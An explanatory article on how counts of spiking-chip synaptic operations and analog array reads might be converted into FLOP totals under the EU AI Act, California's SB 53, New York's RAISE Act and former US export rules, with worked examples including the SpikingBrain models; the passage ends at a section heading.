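# Converting Synaptic Operations into FLOP-Equivalents for AI Compute Thresholds

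## What compute thresholds measure and what spiking and in-memory chips do

A compute threshold is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model above which its developer takes on extra legal duties, such as notifying an authority, testing the model for serious risks and protecting it against theft. The EU AI Act sets its threshold for the most capable general-purpose models at 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), and California's SB 53 uses 10^26. Both figures suit hardware whose operations are easy to count, especially the graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip developers use to train nearly all large models.

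Neuromorphic chips, which are inspired by the brain, pass brief signals called spikes between simulated neurons and compute mainly when a spike arrives. Analog in-memory chips multiply by passing currents through the memory cells that store the model's weights. A developer who trained a model on either kind would have a count of spikes or array readings, but no FLOP total to compare with the threshold. Someone would have to convert that count into FLOPs, and the result depends heavily on the conversion method.

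### FLOP, MACs and the case for counting them

A computer stores a floating-point number as significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation, so that one format can hold very large and very small values. One FLOP is one addition or one multiplication of such numbers. Neural networks mostly use the two together, because an artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, a stored number that sets how strongly that input matters, and adds up the products. Multiplying one input by its weight and adding the result to the running sum is a multiply-accumulate (MAC), which by convention counts as two operations.

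FLOP measures the total number of floating-point operations and FLOP/s the number performed per second, though writers often use "FLOPs" for both. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 GPU, which can perform 312 trillion FLOP/s, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, 1,000 A100s would need about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. In practice they would need longer, because real training runs do not keep chips at their peak speed.

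Legislators took an interest in this total because language models improve predictably as it grows. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of many sizes and measured their loss, the error a model makes in predicting the next piece of text. Loss was proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.05, so ten times the compute cut the loss by roughly 11%. The trend held over more than six orders of magnitude, and the shape of the network had little effect on it.

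The same paper contains the arithmetic that regulators now use. When a model processes one token (a word or part of a word), each of its parameters, which are mostly weights, takes part in about one MAC, or 2 FLOP. In training, a backward pass follows, in which the computer works out how to adjust each parameter, and this costs about twice as much again, 4 FLOP. Hence:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

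The formula leaves out the computation that grows with context length, which is small for large models with moderate context lengths. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens and get 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The Commission relies on compute because it combines model size and quantity of data into a single number that providers can estimate fairly easily. Heim and Koessler add that a developer can estimate this number before training starts, and that outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it.

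None of these authors treats compute as a measure of danger. Heim and Koessler want it to be an initial filter that brings a model to a regulator's notice, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls it "only a very imperfect proxy for risk". Sam McCandlish and Kaplan, who led the scaling-law paper and later co-founded Anthropic, have also recently pointed to its limits. In December 2026 McCandlish attributed much recent progress to better algorithms and said that most of that year's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has favoured a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June. On the same day as McCandlish's comments, Kaplan (2026) considered using loss as the limit in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss would need no conversion to FLOP because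 it describes the model's predictions rather than the chip's arithmetic, but Kaplan sees three drawbacks, and existing laws count operations.

The figure of six FLOP per parameter per token assumes a machine that computes every connection for every token, whatever values pass through. Spiking chips are designed to avoid this, so which connections they compute depends on the values.

### Integrate, fire, reset

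Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues (2021), in *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons from Deep Learning*, describe the standard model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Unlike an ordinary artificial neuron it has a memory, a running value known as the membrane potential, which carries over from one time step to the next:

U[t] = β × U[t−1] + W × X[t] − θ × S[t−1]

Here U is the neuron's potential, and β is the fraction of it that remains after each step, with the rest leaking away. X is the input, which is 1 for a spike and 0 for no spike, and W is the weight on that input. When U rises above the threshold θ, the neuron fires a spike and S becomes 1. The last term then lowers U by θ at the next step.

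With the values in the tutorial's sample code (β = 0.9, W = 0.5, θ = 1) and a spike arriving at every step, the potential rises from 0.5 to 0.95 to 1.355. The third value exceeds the threshold, so the neuron fires, and after the reset the potential is 0.72. If the input had stopped after two spikes, the potential would have leaked from 0.95 to 0.86 to 0.77 and on towards zero, and the neuron would not have fired.

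Because X can only be 0 or 1, the chip can compute W × X without multiplying. If a spike arrives, the chip reads W from memory and adds it to the potential, an operation called an accumulate (AC). If no spike arrives, the chip can skip the connection. *Brain-inspired AI for Edge Intelligence* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a conditional addition and describes it as the decisive advantage of spiking networks, because an adder uses less silicon and power than a high-precision multiplier. Passing one spike through one connection is called a synaptic operation, or SynOp.

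Silent neurons need little computation but may still need some. The leak, the threshold test and the reset make up a separate calculation, the neuron update, which a chip that advances in regular time steps may perform even for neurons that don't spike. Connections far outnumber neurons, though. Intel's Hala Point, a neuromorphic machine with 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, supports up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, or about 111 synapses per neuron.

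The savings also depend on the hardware. Cheng and colleagues explain that a GPU runs its threads in lockstep and fetches memory in blocks, so retrieving a single weight for a single spike often loads a whole block of neighbouring weights. A spiking network can therefore lose most of its advantage on a GPU.

The Business Wire announcement of Hala Point's performance reports more than 380 trillion 8-bit synapses and more than 240 trillion neuron operations per second, and neither of these native units is a FLOP, the legal unit. Each synapse here counts as one addition, and the 8-bit weight being added is an integer, which has no exponent, unlike a floating-point number.

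### Multiplying with currents

An analog in-memory array is a grid of wires with a small electrical device at each crossing. Each device stores one weight as its conductance, meaning how readily it lets current through. The chip applies the inputs as voltages along the rows. By Ohm's law, the current through each device equals voltage times conductance, which is the product of input and weight. The currents from all the devices in a column add up on a shared wire, so the current at the bottom is the weighted sum. A converter then turns it into a digital number. Every column does this at the same time, and no circuit in the grid performs a multiplication or an addition as a separate step that could be counted.

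### One small layer on three chips

A layer that connects each of 100 inputs to each of 100 outputs has 10,000 weights. Suppose 10 of the inputs are active at a given moment and the other 90 are zero.

| Chip | What happens | Native count |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | Every input meets every weight, zeros included | 10,000 MACs (20,000 FLOP) |
| Spiking chip | Each of 10 spikes adds its weight to 100 neurons | 1,000 accumulates (1,000 SynOps) |
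| Analog array | 100 voltages go in, 100 summed currents come out | 1 read |

On the GPU, 9,000 of the 10,000 MACs multiply a weight by zero and don't change the result. The spiking chip skips those and performs the other 1,000 as additions, plus up to 100 neuron updates. The in-memory array processes all 10,000 crossings at once, and the rows at zero volts contribute no current.

The three chips do similar but not identical work. An active input on the GPU can take any value, whereas all spikes are identical, so a spiking network usually needs several time steps to convey what the GPU handles in one pass. With ten steps and ten spikes in each, the spiking chip is back at 10,000 accumulates. The analog result is approximate because conductances drift and currents are noisy.

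Even so, the gap is large enough to determine whether a training run crosses a legal threshold. Suppose a whole run had the same proportions as this layer in a single time step, and each accumulate counted as one FLOP. A run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP on GPUs, twice the EU threshold, would then count as 10^24 on spiking chips, a tenth of the threshold. Counting each array read as one operation would give 10^21.

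### The claim that thresholds do not apply

Waggoner (2024) warned in *The Looming Regulatory Gap* that new hardware, including neuromorphic chips, would make rules based only on compute obsolete or insufficient. Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) go further in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, calling compute-based thresholds "inapplicable" to neuromorphic systems. They argue that such thresholds assume a link between the amount of arithmetic and capability, while a neuromorphic chip's work depends on the number of meaningful events, which do not map one-to-one to FLOP. They conclude that a powerful system could stay below every threshold, and support this by comparing IBM's NorthPole chip with a GPU.

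Kashif and colleagues propose that, in place of FLOP, regulators require makers of chips for small devices to publish how much energy a chip uses per output on a standard benchmark. They cite about 0.0025 millijoules for recognising a handwritten digit on Loihi 2, compared with 10 to 30 millijoules on GPUs with similar accuracy. They also propose logging how many synapses change while a chip is in use, since many neuromorphic chips keep learning after deployment.

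Part of the proposal does not measure what the EU threshold covers, which is the total number of operations over the whole of training. The paper defines FLOPs as operations per second, and its energy figures come from running finished models. The energy used in one inference is a poor guide to how much computation went into making the model. A regulator who adopted the proposal would learn something useful about efficiency but still not know whether the developer had to notify.

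The point about mapping is harder to dismiss, but it is not enough to establish the conclusion. A threshold can use a conventional conversion as long as people agree on it, and counting a MAC as two operations is already a convention. Training compute also need not be limited to floating-point operations. Heim and Koessler define it as the total number of operations, whether integer, floating-point or other, because the dominant type could change. Kashif and colleagues' claim would hold in full if defensible conversions of the same training run regularly fell on opposite sides of the threshold. If the conversions mostly agreed, the threshold would be better described as inconvenient than as "inapplicable".

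### Who needs a converted figure

The most obvious user of a conversion from synaptic operations to FLOP is a developer who must file a notification. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider of a model that meets the EU threshold, or foreseeably will, has two weeks to report the model's compute in FLOP to two significant figures and describe how it made the estimate. For a spiking run, that description would have to include the event count and the conversion factor. Two significant figures seems too precise when the choice of method can change the result twentyfold.

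No such filing looks imminent. Hala Point, running at full capacity for a year, would perform about 1.2 × 10^22 synaptic operations. If each operation counts as one FLOP, the machine would need more than 800 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. The Commission also has a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, above which it generally treats a model that can generate language, images or video as general-purpose. Nine such machines together could exceed that threshold in a year.

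A regulator who receives a converted figure has to check it, knowing that the developer had a reason to prefer a conversion factor that kept the total low. If no figure has been filed, the regulator may have to estimate compute from the hardware. One of the Commission's two methods does this by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed in FLOP/s and the share of that speed actually achieved. For a machine whose maker states its spiking performance in synapses per second, the regulator needs a conversion to get the peak speed in FLOP/s.

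Heim and Koessler observed in 2024 that no standard method existed for measuring training compute. They did not consider the details critical, because the compute behind the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30% disagreement over the count equals about ten weeks of growth, while a factor of 20 equals more than two years. The Commission has the power to adjust the EU thresholds and has committed to reviewing its guidelines as technology develops, so it could settle on a factor for synaptic operations before any developer has a stake in the answer.

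## Step one: find out which operations the rule counts

An 8-bit addition on a spiking chip counts towards California's compute threshold but may not count towards the EU's, because the AI Act measures training in floating-point operations and defines that term. Anyone producing or checking a converted figure therefore has to start with the exact wording of the rule that applies. Many summaries use "FLOPs" regardless of the unit in the law.

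### The EU definition

Article 51(2) of the AI Act sets the threshold. If the cumulative computation used to train a general-purpose model, "measured in floating point operations", is greater than 10^25, regulators presume that the model has high-impact capabilities and belongs in the systemic-risk class. The provider can contest this presumption but has to show why it is wrong.

Point 67 of *Article 3* defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". It describes these numbers as a subset of the real numbers that computers typically store with an exponent, which the integer weights on a spiking chip do not have.

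Applying the definition strictly gives odd results. Copying a floating-point number from one place in memory to another would count as a FLOP, because storing a value is an assignment. Training involves an enormous amount of copying, which the standard formula of 6 × parameters × training tokens leaves out. The definition would also exclude the integer additions that a spiking network uses to compute.

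The definition describes how computers store the numbers, which suggests that whether an operation counts depends on storage format. One could argue that integer operations count anyway, because every whole number that fits in an 8-bit weight also has an exact floating-point form. On that reading, 3 and 5 both belong to the subset of real numbers in the definition, and adding them "involves" floating-point numbers whatever circuit does the adding. But this would make the word "floating-point" nearly redundant.

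The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, replaced the definition of a safety component and added two definitions of company size but did not change point 67. Under Article 51(3), the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block, so a provider should check for one before filing. The Commission cannot use this power to change the definition, so extending point 67 to integer operations would require another amending regulation.

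### How the Commission adds up a training run

The annex to the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines supplies much of the missing detail. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to fine providers since August 2026, so in practice the annex is the document to work from.

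"Training compute" has two meanings there. For the lower criterion of 10^23 FLOP, which picks out general-purpose models, a provider counts only the computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold the provider counts a cumulative total. Under recital 111 of the Act, this takes in activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". The Commission's examples put the boundary here:

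| Part of the cumulative total | Outside it |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Evaluations and red-teaming |
| Generating private synthetic data, discarded samples included | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Earlier training of weights that the model inherits or merges | Training a parent model whose outputs the new model learns from (distillation) |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as reward models |
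| | Research that helps only through the lessons people learn from it |
| | Recomputing activations to save memory |

When a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, the computation used to generate all 100 counts. A developer who generates training data on a neuromorphic chip will therefore need the event log from that work too, even though no weights changed during it. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, published estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run, so a developer's publicly quoted figure may be lower than the total that counts under the rule.

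The exclusion for recomputed activations matters for spiking chips because it shows that the Commission does not require a count of every operation the hardware performs. Activations are the intermediate results of the forward pass, and the backward pass needs them again. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so a developer may discard some and calculate them a second time. On an ordinary GPU, these repeated calculations are all floating-point operations, yet the provider may leave them out of the count.

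One sentence in the annex comes close to addressing integers: "all operations should be counted equally, independently of floating-point precision". "All operations" seems to include integer operations, but "independently of floating-point precision" suggests that the drafters were thinking of floating-point numbers of different sizes, since integers have no floating-point precision. The sentence requires developers to count an 8-bit floating-point operation the same as a 32-bit one, but leaves open whether integer arithmetic counts at all.

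### Two methods that agree only on a GPU

The European Commission describes two ways of estimating the total. The hardware-based approach, already described, multiplies chips (N), seconds (L), peak FLOP/s per chip (H) and the share of that peak achieved (U):

C = N × L × H × U

One of the Commission's examples is an image generator that took 200,000 hours of A100 time to train, or 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds. At a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

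The architecture-based approach starts from the design of the model. The provider multiplies the number of full passes, each one forward and one backward, by the operations in a full pass. For some dense language models this reduces to the familiar six operations per parameter (P) and training token (D):

C ≈ 6 × P × D

A token counts each time the model trains on it. Another of the Commission's models had 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion and the total is roughly 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

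The two approaches should give similar answers on a GPU, which computes every connection, but not on a spiking chip. The hardware formula reflects the operations the chip performed, so connections without a spike add nothing, while 6 × P × D assumes that every connection takes part. In the small layer from the previous section, with 10 of 100 inputs active, the chip performs 1,000 accumulates, while the dense design requires 20,000 FLOP. H is also a problem, because the annex allows for "other hardware units" besides GPUs but gives H in FLOP/s, and on a strict reading of point 67 a chip with only integer circuits has a peak speed of zero.

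Providers may use any method if, in their best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30%. This margin is for errors in estimation, such as a forecast made before training has finished, and it could easily cover some gaps in a spike log. It is too small to cover a disagreement about what to count, because treating an accumulate as two operations instead of one doubles the figure, and the difference between the two methods is much larger than that.

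A provider whose spiking chips performed no floating-point operations could still have a general-purpose model, because the criterion of 10^23 FLOP is only indicative. The Commission chose it as typical of models with a billion parameters and a large amount of training data, and allows exceptions in both directions. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training used 10^24 FLOP, and an exceptionally versatile model is general-purpose even below 10^23.

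### Integers count in California and New York

California's SB 53 covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 "computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)". New York's RAISE Act uses the same measure (Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). The integer additions on a spiking chip are plainly computational operations. Analog operations could count too, because the "e.g." makes integer and floating-point arithmetic only examples, but the wording includes no method for counting them.

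Under both laws, the total includes compute used for later modifications, such as fine-tuning, as well as the original training run. Neither law has an equivalent of the Commission's annex. The definition gives no formula or error margin and doesn't specify whether a multiply-accumulate is one operation or two. For a developer using spiking chips, California's law resolves the hardest question under the EU rules but leaves open several that the EU has dealt with.

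Gluck notes that California's Department of Technology may recommend changes to the definition of a frontier model before 1 January 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them. New York's regulators can make rules directly, so they may be able to explain how to count operations without new legislation.

The RAISE Act also shows why summaries need care, because two of them define the covered models differently. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lawyers at Cravath, write in *Beyond FLOPs* that the act takes effect in January 2027 and covers models that used more than 10^26 FLOPs at a compute cost above $100 million, as well as models distilled from them. Gluck's chart follows the text as the governor signed it, with amendments, in December 2025, and its definition includes neither the cost test nor the distillation clause.

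Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also give California's threshold as 10^26 "FLOPs", omitting integer operations. The omission rarely matters on GPUs, but someone checking a spiking run could take it literally and conclude that California's threshold doesn't apply. They also use FLOPs to describe the US Treasury's rule on investment in Chinese AI companies, so the unit is worth checking in the regulation itself. By their account, the rule prohibits certain transactions involving systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs, or 10^24 if the data are mainly biological sequences, and requires notification of others involving systems above 10^23.

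### The export rule that spelled out an operation

American regulators counted integer operations from the start. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* identifies the order as the first working compute threshold. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for a reporting rule under it is now only of historical interest.

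The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, gave a more detailed definition in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule created an entry called 4E091 for the weights of advanced models. Exporting the unpublished weights of a model trained with 10^26 or more operations would have required a licence, subject to exceptions. A technical note defined operations as "mathematical operations" used in pre-training and any later training, excluding the collection and curation of data.

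The note then derived the familiar factor of six from a single layer that connects I inputs to O outputs and has no biases (constants that a network may add to each sum).

1. Each output has one weight for each input, so the layer has N = I × O parameters.
2. The forward pass uses each weight once. That takes N multiply-accumulates, or 2N FLOP "assuming floating point arithmetic".
3. The backward pass takes 2N multiply-accumulates, or 4N FLOP. Half of them work out how each weight should change, and the other half pass the error back to the layer before.
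4. One training example therefore costs 6N FLOP, and a data set of D examples costs 6 × N × D.

For the layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, N is 10,000 and each training example takes 60,000 FLOP. The count is the same when 90 of the inputs are zero, because the derivation doesn't depend on their values.

The count in this example is partly a convention. A model with only one layer has no earlier layer to pass the error to, so a program could skip that half of the backward pass and finish with 4N operations. The note still counts 6N, which fits its general instruction to include the operations required for every step of training "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations". Under that instruction, a developer would have had little basis for claiming a lower total because its chip skipped the zeros.

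Another part of 4E091 relied on an explicitly hypothetical count. The entry excluded any model trained with fewer operations than someone would need to match the most capable published model using the most efficient published methods. To apply the exclusion, an exporter would have had to compare its own total with the total for a training run that might never have taken place. American rule-making therefore has a precedent for regulating by what a different run would have required, although nobody ever had to put it into practice.

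The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The text remained in the Code of Federal Regulations for another year and a half, according to a mid-2026 review of export controls by the law firm Miller & Chevalier. Another firm, Pillsbury, reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that the instruction not to enforce was itself a rule subject to congressional review.

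The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded most of the earlier rule on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists 4E091 among the deletions. The new rule's control on data centres depends on the chips' rated capacity (their total processing performance), so it doesn't require a training total. Although 4E091 no longer applies, it is still a useful example of how a regulator defined an operation without tying it to one kind of chip.

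### What Washington might do next

Congress may override state AI laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a bipartisan draft that would do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state laws and would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). These were two of dozens of AI bills before Congress that month (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). If one of them displaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the clearest legal wording on integer operations would be lost, and a developer of spiking models would have to work out which operations the new law counts.

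The executive branch has its own framework, which followed Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. When Conner examined it that October in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the administration had not released the text, and outsiders could not tell which models it covered. It was therefore unclear whether the framework counts operations at all.

### Three readings of one addition

A spike arrives, and the chip adds an 8-bit integer weight to a neuron's potential. These texts support three ways of counting that addition.

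A synaptic operation counts as zero on a literal reading, because it is not a floating-point operation, and as one on a functional reading, because it is a mathematical operation like any other. An equivalent reading ignores the chip's own operations and counts those a conventional machine would have needed for the same training. The table applies each reading to the 100 × 100 layer with ten active inputs, and then to an imaginary training run with the same proportions throughout. It leaves out neuron updates.

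| Reading | One step of the layer | Run of 6 × 10^24 accumulates | Against the EU's 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0 | 0 | Below |
| Functional | 1,000 | 6 × 10^24 | Below |
| Equivalent | 20,000 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Above |

If the rule counts equivalent operations, the run would pass the EU threshold before a tenth of training was complete and would finish above California's 10^26 threshold.

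The literal reading rests on point 67 of the AI Act and has strong textual support in the EU. Executive Order 14110 used the phrase "integer or floating-point operations" eight months before the Act was adopted. European legislators could have used the same phrase but wrote a definition limited to floating-point numbers. A company facing a fine could reasonably argue that it was entitled to rely on that definition.

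But the results are hard to defend. Switching a chip's neuron potentials to floating-point numbers would raise the count from zero to the full total without meaningfully changing the model. A developer who managed to do all its training in 8-bit integers on ordinary GPUs could also report zero. The Commission has good reason to resist an interpretation that would let developers avoid the presumption by choosing a number format. It has also already departed from the definition by leaving out assignments and recomputed activations.

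The functional reading fits the California and New York laws almost perfectly. Heim and Koessler's definition of training compute also supports it, because it includes integer operations. Support in the EU is weaker. Article 51(2) refers to computation "measured in" floating-point operations, but a unit of measurement need not describe the thing measured, just as an electric motor's power can be given in horsepower. The European Commission's instruction to count all operations equally also supports the functional reading, as does its general formula, which multiplies the number of passes by the operations "performed" in each and so leaves out connections that the chip skipped.

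The best textual support for the equivalent reading is 4E091, which counts the operations "required" for training regardless of implementation. This reading is attractive because the same model would receive the same total on any chip. If compute matters as a rough guide to capability, a model shouldn't seem less capable because it was trained on efficient hardware. The Commission's formula, 6 × P × D, would produce this kind of total if a provider applied it to a spiking network.

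But the Commission offers that formula only for some dense models, and the reason it doesn't suit others weakens the case for the equivalent reading. Many recent language models use a mixture-of-experts design, which, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn explain, sends each input to a subset of smaller expert networks. Developers normally count only the experts used, even though the input determines which ones those are. A spiking chip that skips silent connections does something similar on a much finer scale, so it would be strange to leave skipped operations out of the count for mixture-of-experts models but include them for spiking chips.

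The equivalent reading also needs a conventional machine for comparison, and 4E091 does not specify one for a spiking network. Suppose the small layer runs for ten time steps. A GPU simulating every connection at every step would need 200,000 FLOP, while an ordinary network doing the same job in a single pass would need 20,000. Both figures fit the word "equivalent", though the first is ten times the second.

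The functional count is therefore the one to use for California and New York, and it keeps the hypothetical run below 10^26. It is also the most defensible main figure for the EU, but it remains an interpretation until the Commission or the Court of Justice addresses integer operations. A provider relying on it should say so in the filing and include the dense count. If the two counts fall on opposite sides of 10^25, the provider would be wise to approach the Commission's AI Office before training ends. Reporting zero would be risky because it depends on how point 67 is read, and it might achieve nothing, since the Commission can designate a model below the threshold anyway.

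## Step two: establish where the training ran

A spiking model needs a converted figure only if a spiking or analog chip did some of the training. Developers usually train spiking networks on GPUs and then transfer the finished weights to a neuromorphic chip, if they use one at all. In that case the training total is an ordinary FLOP count, whatever chip later runs the model. Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) explain in *SpikingBrain2.0* that most work on large language models still relies on GPUs because neuromorphic hardware is not yet widely available.

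Whoever produces or checks the figure therefore has to find out which machine adjusted the weights. There are five main possibilities, and one model's training can involve several of them.

| How the model learned | What to count | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking network trained on GPUs | Every connection at every time step, forward and backward | GPU time, or 6 × P × D × time steps |
| Conventional model converted to spikes | The original training and any training added during conversion | GPU time or 6 × P × D for each part |
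| Learning on a digital neuromorphic chip | Synaptic operations, neuron updates and weight updates | Event log and a conversion factor |
| Training on analog arrays | The arrays' multiplications and the digital work around them | Array sizes and number of reads, plus an ordinary count |
| Learning after deployment | Weight changes made after release, if the law includes them | Whichever method suits the hardware |

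### Surrogate gradients and the cost of time steps

Developers normally train a neural network by calculating how a small change in each weight would affect its output error. Spikes make this difficult. In the earlier example, two input spikes left the neuron's potential at 0.95, just short of its threshold of 1. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.51 would lift the potential to 0.97, still too low for the neuron to fire. Because the output doesn't change, the calculated gradient is zero and training leaves the weight as it is.

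The usual solution is a surrogate gradient. The forward pass keeps the all-or-nothing spike, but in the backward pass the software replaces the sudden jump with a smooth curve that is steepest near the threshold. A neuron at 0.95 then has a useful gradient, while one far below the threshold has a much weaker one. Cheng and colleagues credit surrogate gradients with the recent revival of spiking networks, which researchers could now train with standard deep learning methods.

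The cost grows with the number of time steps because a neuron's potential carries over from one step to the next. A spike at step 1 can contribute to an error at step 10. To trace that influence, the software treats ten time steps as ten copies of the network in a row, all with the same weights. It runs forward through all ten and then backward through all ten, a procedure known as backpropagation through time. A GPU running ordinary dense code computes every connection in every copy, so:

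training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens × time steps

For the 100 × 100 layer, ten time steps raise the compute per training example from 60,000 FLOP to 600,000, plus a little more for neuron updates.

The last term, the number of time steps per token, is easy to leave out, and omitting it could put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. The standard formula gives 3 × 10^24 FLOP for a spiking model with 50 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. With four time steps per token, the true figure is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold.

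The hardware-based method avoids this mistake because extra time steps increase GPU time. But GPU time also includes any recomputation of discarded potentials, which the EU rules let the provider leave out.

### SpikingBrain

Conversion starts with an already trained conventional model. The developer replaces its activations with spikes and often trains it further to recover lost accuracy. The best-documented large example is a pair of Chinese Academy of Sciences language models built from the open model Qwen2.5-7B (Pan, Feng and colleagues, *SpikingBrain*, 2025).

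The team first replaced much of Qwen's attention mechanism, the part that relates each token to earlier ones, with versions that need less computation. It then continued training on hundreds of GPUs made by the Chinese company MetaX. SpikingBrain-7B was trained on about 150 billion more tokens. SpikingBrain-76B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 12 billion of its 76 billion parameters for each token, was trained on about 160 billion. Qwen2.5-7B had already been trained on 18 trillion tokens.

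No multiplier for time steps applies here because Pan and colleagues collapse the steps into one during training. They divide each activation by a threshold and round the result to a whole number of spikes. The finished model spreads the spikes over time only when it runs on suitable hardware. A count of 5, for example, can become the binary digits 101, or two spikes over three steps. The main benchmark results came from models still in floating-point format, and the spiking conversion of the 7B model took only about an hour and a half on one GPU.

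The standard formula can therefore be applied separately to the added training and to the training that produced Qwen's weights:

| Model | Added training | Inherited training | Total | Added share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpikingBrain-7B | 6 × 7 billion × 150 billion = 6.3 × 10^21 | 6 × 7 billion × 18 trillion = 7.6 × 10^23 | 7.6 × 10^23 | 0.8% |
| SpikingBrain-76B | 6 × 12 billion × 160 billion = 1.2 × 10^22 | 7.6 × 10^23 | 7.7 × 10^23 | 1.5% |

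These figures leave out a final round of fine-tuning on 1.15 million samples. With 8,000 tokens per sample, this round would add at most about 4 × 10^20 FLOP to the 7B model's total. The larger model's experts began as copies of Qwen's weights, but copying them did not repeat the training, so Qwen's training compute counts only once.

The inherited training makes up about 99% of both totals. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider that starts from existing weights must include the compute used to train them in the cumulative total. Reporting only the 7B model's added training would understate its total by a factor of about 120, which is a larger error than the twentyfold difference between counting methods in the small layer. Even with the inherited compute included, both totals are about one-thirteenth of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold.

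Pan and colleagues report hardware figures that allow a partial check. Each GPU processed 1,558 tokens per second, at 23.4% of peak speed. At 42 billion FLOP per token, each GPU was doing about 65 trillion FLOP/s of useful work, which implies a peak of roughly 280 trillion FLOP/s. A reviewer could compare that peak with the manufacturer's specification. It is at least plausible, since it is slightly below the A100's 312 trillion.

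The paper also reports that about 69% of possible spikes are absent when the 7B model runs. That figure applies to the finished model on hardware that can skip silent connections. Subtracting 69% from the training total would be wrong, because the GPUs did the full dense calculation.

### Who has to report inherited compute

The Chinese Academy of Sciences did not train Qwen, so a large cumulative compute total would not automatically make it responsible for the resulting model under EU law. The Commission treats someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model as the provider of a new one only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

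A third of Qwen's total is 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 40 times what the team added to make SpikingBrain-7B. The team would have needed to train on roughly 6 trillion further tokens to reach that threshold. If the team released the model in the EU, it would probably not count as the provider of a new general-purpose model on this criterion.

A modifier who doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it has to use a fixed figure. For a model without systemic risk, this is a third of 10^23, or 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. SpikingBrain-76B's added training falls below that if only its 12 billion active parameters count, but counting all 76 billion would give 7.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is above it. The choice doesn't matter here because Qwen's size and token count are public, so its compute can be estimated. It could matter for someone who converts a less well-documented model.

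The Commission treats later development by the same provider as part of the original model's life, so when a company converts its own model, the extra compute counts toward that model's running total. An outside developer who converts a systemic-risk model becomes responsible for a new model only if the conversion meets the one-third test. The new model is then also presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

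The rules for inherited weights and distillation both apply to SpikingBrain2.0. Pan and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B and also used it as a teacher, training the new model to match its outputs. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train a teacher model. But Qwen3-4B also supplied most of the new model's weights, so its training compute still counts toward the cumulative total.

The compute for the added training is harder to calculate than it was for the 2025 models. The language model took 4,656 hours of A100 time, which is about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP at 50% utilisation, the Commission's assumption in one of its own examples. The standard formula gives only about 9 × 10^20 FLOP, even if every fine-tuning sample is assumed to be the maximum length. This threefold difference is far outside the 30% margin, even though the training used no spiking chips. One reason for it is that the formula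 omits the extra work that long contexts require, and the team trained on sequences of up to 512,000 tokens. GPU time per billion tokens rose from 133 hours with short sequences to 307 hours with the longest. The formula also omits the teacher's forward passes, and the real utilisation may have been well below 50%. The provider would need the measured utilisation to resolve the difference.

### Learning on a neuromorphic chip

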